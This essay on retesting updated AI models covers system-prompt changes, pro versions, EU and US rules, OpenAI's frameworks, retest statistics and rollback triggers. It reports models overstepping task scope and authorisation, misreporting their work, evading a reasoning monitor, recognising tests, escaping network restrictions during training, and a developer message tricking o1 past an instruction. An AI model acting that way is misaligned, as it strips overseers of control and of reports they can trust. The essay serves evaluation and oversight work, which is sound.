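OpenAI's emergency fix for GPT-4o shows that a system prompt can noticeably change a model's behaviour within hours, so a new prompt needs its own tests. Customers' prompts can also change behaviour. When OpenAI let developers add their own instructions to o1, it trained the model to put OpenAI's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. It then tested how well o1 handled conflicts between them, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on all but one test. In that test, OpenAI instructed the model not to output a certain phrase, and a developer's message was designed to trick it into doing so. The o1 model resisted in 70% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

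The same prompt can also work differently after a model's parameters change. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises customers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already writes more briefly than earlier models. A customer who moves to a new version should test it with the prompt the product will use.

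New tools give a model new ways to cause harm. Before OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT function that searches the web and writes reports, it ran extra tests on the risks of browsing. The *Deep research system card* reports that OpenAI strengthened protections for personal information found online and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. Tests of the model without a browser could not have shown whether either protection worked.

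#### Whether "pro" versions need their own tests

OpenAI also sells "pro" versions, which appear to use the same parameters as the standard model but make several attempts at each question in parallel and select the best. For o3-pro, the company referred readers to the safety results for o3. For the pro version of GPT-5, it called the standard model's results "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the tests. It did test the pro version on biology, because the standard model was already near the "High" threshold and parallel attempts could raise the score.

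The defence of this practice is that a safety test should already cover whatever customers could build around a model. Anyone can ask the standard model the same question ten times and have another model choose the best answer, so if that were dangerous, the standard model would not be safe to release either. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover the whole system, not just the model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped the tests because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Others have since asked for separate results for later pro versions, including the one based on GPT-5.4.

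The defence is sound only if the company tested the standard model with strong tools and many attempts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that use the most capable settings and the best software available for getting results out of the model. A test of the standard model with one attempt per question would not meet that description.

How much difference the extra attempts make depends on the task. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

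1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 20% and eight attempts, the formula gives an 83% chance of at least one success. The real gain is usually smaller, because attempts at the same question often fail for the same reason and the software may select the wrong answer. It will be closest to the formula when answers are easy to check, such as whether a program breaks into a test computer. A plan for laboratory work is much harder to check without doing the work. So if a model is near a threshold for hacking, its pro version needs new hacking tests at least as much as GPT-5's pro version needed new biology tests.

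Refusal tests usually carry over better, although a company should check that the software doesn't pick the one answer out of eight that complied. If each attempt can use tools, misbehaviour also becomes more frequent. Eight agents that each do something reckless in one session out of 10,000 will together do so about once in 1,250 requests.

### What the rules count as a changed model

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" for AI systems, but not for the general-purpose models inside them. For a system, it is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the law or alters the system's intended purpose. Since the Commission treats a developer's model as the same one throughout its life, a new snapshot does not automatically restart the legal process. The code of practice and two American state laws deal with updates more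 directly:

| Rule | Change that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | one that seriously weakens the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, such as more post-training, new tools or more computation per answer | the developer updates its report to the EU's AI Office; for a deliberate change, it does so before release |
| European Commission's guidelines | another company modifies the model with more than a third of the original training compute | that company becomes the provider of the modified model |
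| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | the developer publishes a transparency report by the time it deploys the version |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | much the same as in California, after amendments | much the same as in California |

The Commission's threshold is easy to apply but has little to do with behaviour. A single update changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but another company would have to train Kimi K2.5 on about 10 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, because the model was already trained on about 30 trillion, including those used for K2. At 10 billion tokens a day, the rate in the earlier example of training on live use, that would take 1,000 days.

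California law lets large developers define when a model is "substantially modified", but they have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. This lets the definition keep up with the technology, though two companies could treat the same update differently and both comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under the Californian law and as a public summary of its framework under the EU code. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI says it will complete a new risk assessment and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are

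- a material change in capabilities through further post-training
- new uses, or new connections to OpenAI's other systems, that materially increase risk
- a serious incident

It gives no numerical threshold for any of these. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, though this commitment does not require it to repeat the tests. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

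The six-month rule will probably matter little for a company that releases a new main version every seven weeks, because a model is unlikely to stay among the most capable for six months. If one does, a more capable model will be less than 30 days away about 61% of the time (30 ÷ 49). The rule is more useful for a model that stays in service for a long time while the company adds tools to it.

OpenAI's wording of the first exception leaves another gap. The code excuses a developer if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) are all unchanged. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, so a model that had become more likely to deceive people, without becoming more capable, would meet OpenAI's exception but not the code's.

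OpenAI (2026) said when it published the framework in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous threshold for which OpenAI has not already documented adequate safeguards. This includes small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and new conditions of use such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Smaller models distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it) ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below the "High" threshold. OpenAI's current models are above that threshold in several fields, so the exemption does not cover models distilled from them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that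 OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so these details may already be out of date.

None of these rules would clearly have required new tests for the GPT-4o update. They deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and the update did not make GPT-4o much more capable. The promises OpenAI made after the rollback cover that kind of fault better than any of the legal texts.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

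In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. On 28 September, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model did not stay closely enough within the scope and authorisation of its task, and did not report well enough on the work it had done.

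Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives more detail from The Wall Street Journal's original report. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done.

On the other hand, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up on a task when it ran into difficulty. Jain described this as a trade-off. A model that works around every obstacle will sometimes work around a deliberate restriction. A company that chose its releases by how many tasks they finished might have preferred GPT-6.1 to its predecessor, so the minimum requirements for any release should include limits on unauthorised actions.

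In a separate incident from the decision, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company then paused the training of its most advanced models. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, OpenAI met its August target for detection but missed the 30-minute limit for deciding whether to stop. A company that sets triggers for a rollback also has to decide who may order one at night or at a weekend.

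In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The current arrangement is weak because the two state laws mainly require disclosure, so OpenAI could probably have released the model in the United States after publishing its faults. However, to reach the same decision, a regulator would have needed access to OpenAI's tests and enough staff to judge them within weeks.

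#### How GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar

After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement about 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

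The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter procedures. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users. It also uses safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases.

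The published results are less reassuring than the procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings from the system card:

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of agents | similar |
| Leaving known obstacles out of its reports | more likely |
| Signs of recognising a test | more |
| Avoiding a monitor that reads its reasoning | better in some tests |
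| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI found declines during testing and adjusted what the model refuses |

GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar mainly by behaving about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's last released version. It was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of honest reporting, an area where faults had helped keep OpenAI from releasing 6.1. The decline may have been smaller than in 6.1, but outsiders can't check because Jain's statements about 6.1 gave no scores. If OpenAI published the same few measures for all three models, readers could see what it had achieved in the 50 days.

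GPT-6 Astra is also a questionable standard. The UK AISI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. A version that only matches its predecessor will keep any faults the predecessor introduced. Mowshowitz adds that models are getting better at recognising tests, so a model may have become worse even if its score is unchanged.

OpenAI may have dealt with the other fault by training the model to ask more often. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when it is unclear what the user wants. For tasks that should run unattended, OpenAI advises customers to tell the model to make reversible assumptions, continue, and ask before doing anything destructive. This advice is consistent with such training, but OpenAI may have other reasons for it.

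### How many trials a retest needs

A company that wants to rely on old results has to show that the new version is not much worse. Before the test, it should choose a margin, the largest decline it would accept. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a very small test will almost never find one.

Suppose the old version gives a bad answer with probability p, and the company wants to notice if the new one does so with probability q. For an 80% chance of noticing, with the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

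n = 8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

trials. To notice a rise from 1% to 2%, the company needs about 2,400 trials of each version. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 24,000. By the earlier figures for a model of K2.5's size, 24,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 86 H100-hours and cost about $170 per version. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for skipping automatic tests, though building and checking good test cases takes people much longer.

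The standard of proof should depend on whether people already use the new version. Before launch, the company should release it only if the whole 95% interval for the decline is below the margin. After launch, the company should return to the tested version once the estimated decline exceeds the margin and the interval excludes zero. It shouldn't wait for the whole interval to exceed the margin, because returning to a tested version usually does less harm than leaving a faulty one in use.

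### What to repeat and when to go back

The table is a proposal based on the cases above. It assumes that the company has kept the previous version ready to run.

| Type of change | Tests to repeat before release | Result that should trigger a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-trained model, or a lot more pre-training | everything, including trials with people and the full 20 business days of outside testing | a dangerous ability beyond what the safeguards were built for |
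| More RL, new kinds of task or a new reward | all automatic tests, with and without safety training; honesty, permissions and reward hacking; trials with people if ability scores rise | more unauthorised actions or false reports than the margin allows |
| Small fine-tuning for style or format | automatic tests of behaviour, including flattery; several days of use by experts; a sample of ability tests | a decline beyond the margin, or the same serious complaint from several experts and many users |
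| Distillation or rounding of parameters | ability compared with the original; refusals, jailbreaks and long tasks | safeguards fail more often than in the original |
| More computation per answer | ability tests near any threshold, at the highest setting on sale | a score that may be above the threshold |
| New tool, memory or connection | hidden instructions, privacy and permissions, using the real tool | a leak of private data or an action the user did not allow |
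| New system prompt | refusals, conflicting instructions and flattery | a decline beyond the margin |
| New filters, or a different model behind them | attacks on the whole product; harmless requests | a bypass that works for many kinds of attack |

If an update combines several changes, the company should rerun the tests from every applicable row on the combined version. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's changes separately, and each one looked good.

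A rollback helps only if the old version doesn't have the same fault. If it does, the company can remove a tool, lower usage limits or add a filter. If none of these contains the harm, the company should withdraw the model until it has a fix. A rollback also can't undo actions an agent has already taken, so for agents that can delete data or move money, the company should set smaller margins and limit permissions at first.

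#### Heron 1.1, with more RL and a new reward

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, has trained Heron 1.1 with four more weeks of RL and a new reward for good user ratings. The company has set a margin of 0.2 percentage points for unauthorised actions. It tests both versions on 10,000 agent tasks, and the rate of unauthorised actions is 0.5% for Heron 1 and 0.8% for Heron 1.1.

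The increase is 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.5. The upper end is well above the margin, so Heron 1.1 fails. More trials would narrow the interval but would probably confirm the failure. The company should find out which part of training caused the increase, then release a corrected snapshot.

Because the new reward depends on users' approval, it should also run the flattery tests and should not count good A/B test ratings as independent evidence. If it had released Heron 1.1 before discovering this, it would move the alias back to Heron 1, which would not affect customers who had pinned Heron 1.

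#### Heron 1 Pro, with eight attempts per question

Heron 1 Pro has the same parameters as Heron 1 but makes eight attempts and selects one. Heron 1 scored 35% on the company's hacking test with a single attempt, and the company considers 60% dangerous. Eight attempts could raise the score to as much as 97%, by the formula for repeated attempts, so the old result cannot show that the pro version is safe.

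The pro version scores 54% on the company's test of 400 questions. The upper 95% bound, at 1.64 standard errors, is about 58%, so the pro version passes narrowly. The company can carry over most of Heron 1's results on refusals and honesty after checking a sample. If outside testers later get the pro version above 60% with better tools, the company can switch off the parallel attempts for hacking requests and keep the standard model in service. It should then test whether customers could get a similar score by running Heron 1 eight times themselves.

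#### Heron Live, updated every five hours

The last version learns from its users and changes every five hours, as Cursor's Composer has done, so about 34 snapshots go into service each week. During an outside test of 20 business days, the company would release about 134 more. Testers can therefore only work on a frozen snapshot, and the company has to limit how much the live version differs from it.

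Statistical noise also becomes a problem. Suppose the company checks ten measures after each update, and each check has a 2.5% chance of reporting a decline that isn't real. It would get

34 × 10 × 0.025 = 8.5

false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. If it lowers the chance to 0.1%, it gets about one false alarm every three weeks but needs roughly twice as many trials. For a rise from 1% to 2%, that means about 4,600 per version, which still fits comfortably into five hours.

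The company can manage this version as follows:

1. Before each update, it runs the ten checks and compares the results with the last fully tested snapshot as well as the previous one. Any decline beyond the margin stops the update.
2. Software watches for serious faults in use and can restore the last fully tested snapshot without waiting for a manager's approval.
3. Once a week, the company freezes a snapshot and runs all the automatic tests on it. If it passes, it becomes the new version to return to, but comparisons with an older reference continue.
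4. A new reward, tool or kind of task stops the cycle until the company has run the tests in the matching row of the table.

Comparing a changed model with the last fully tested version guards against the slow decline described earlier. It also fits OpenAI's wording, under which the company judges whether capabilities have materially changed since its last report.

The five-hour cycle is too short to rule out rare faults. If the service handles 100,000 sessions a day, each snapshot serves about 21,000 before the next one replaces it. Even if none of those sessions has a serious incident, the true rate for that snapshot could be about 1 in 7,000. That rate may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose edits a programmer reviews. For a model near a dangerous threshold, or one that runs unattended with access to important systems, the company should stop live updates and go back to releasing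 frozen versions.
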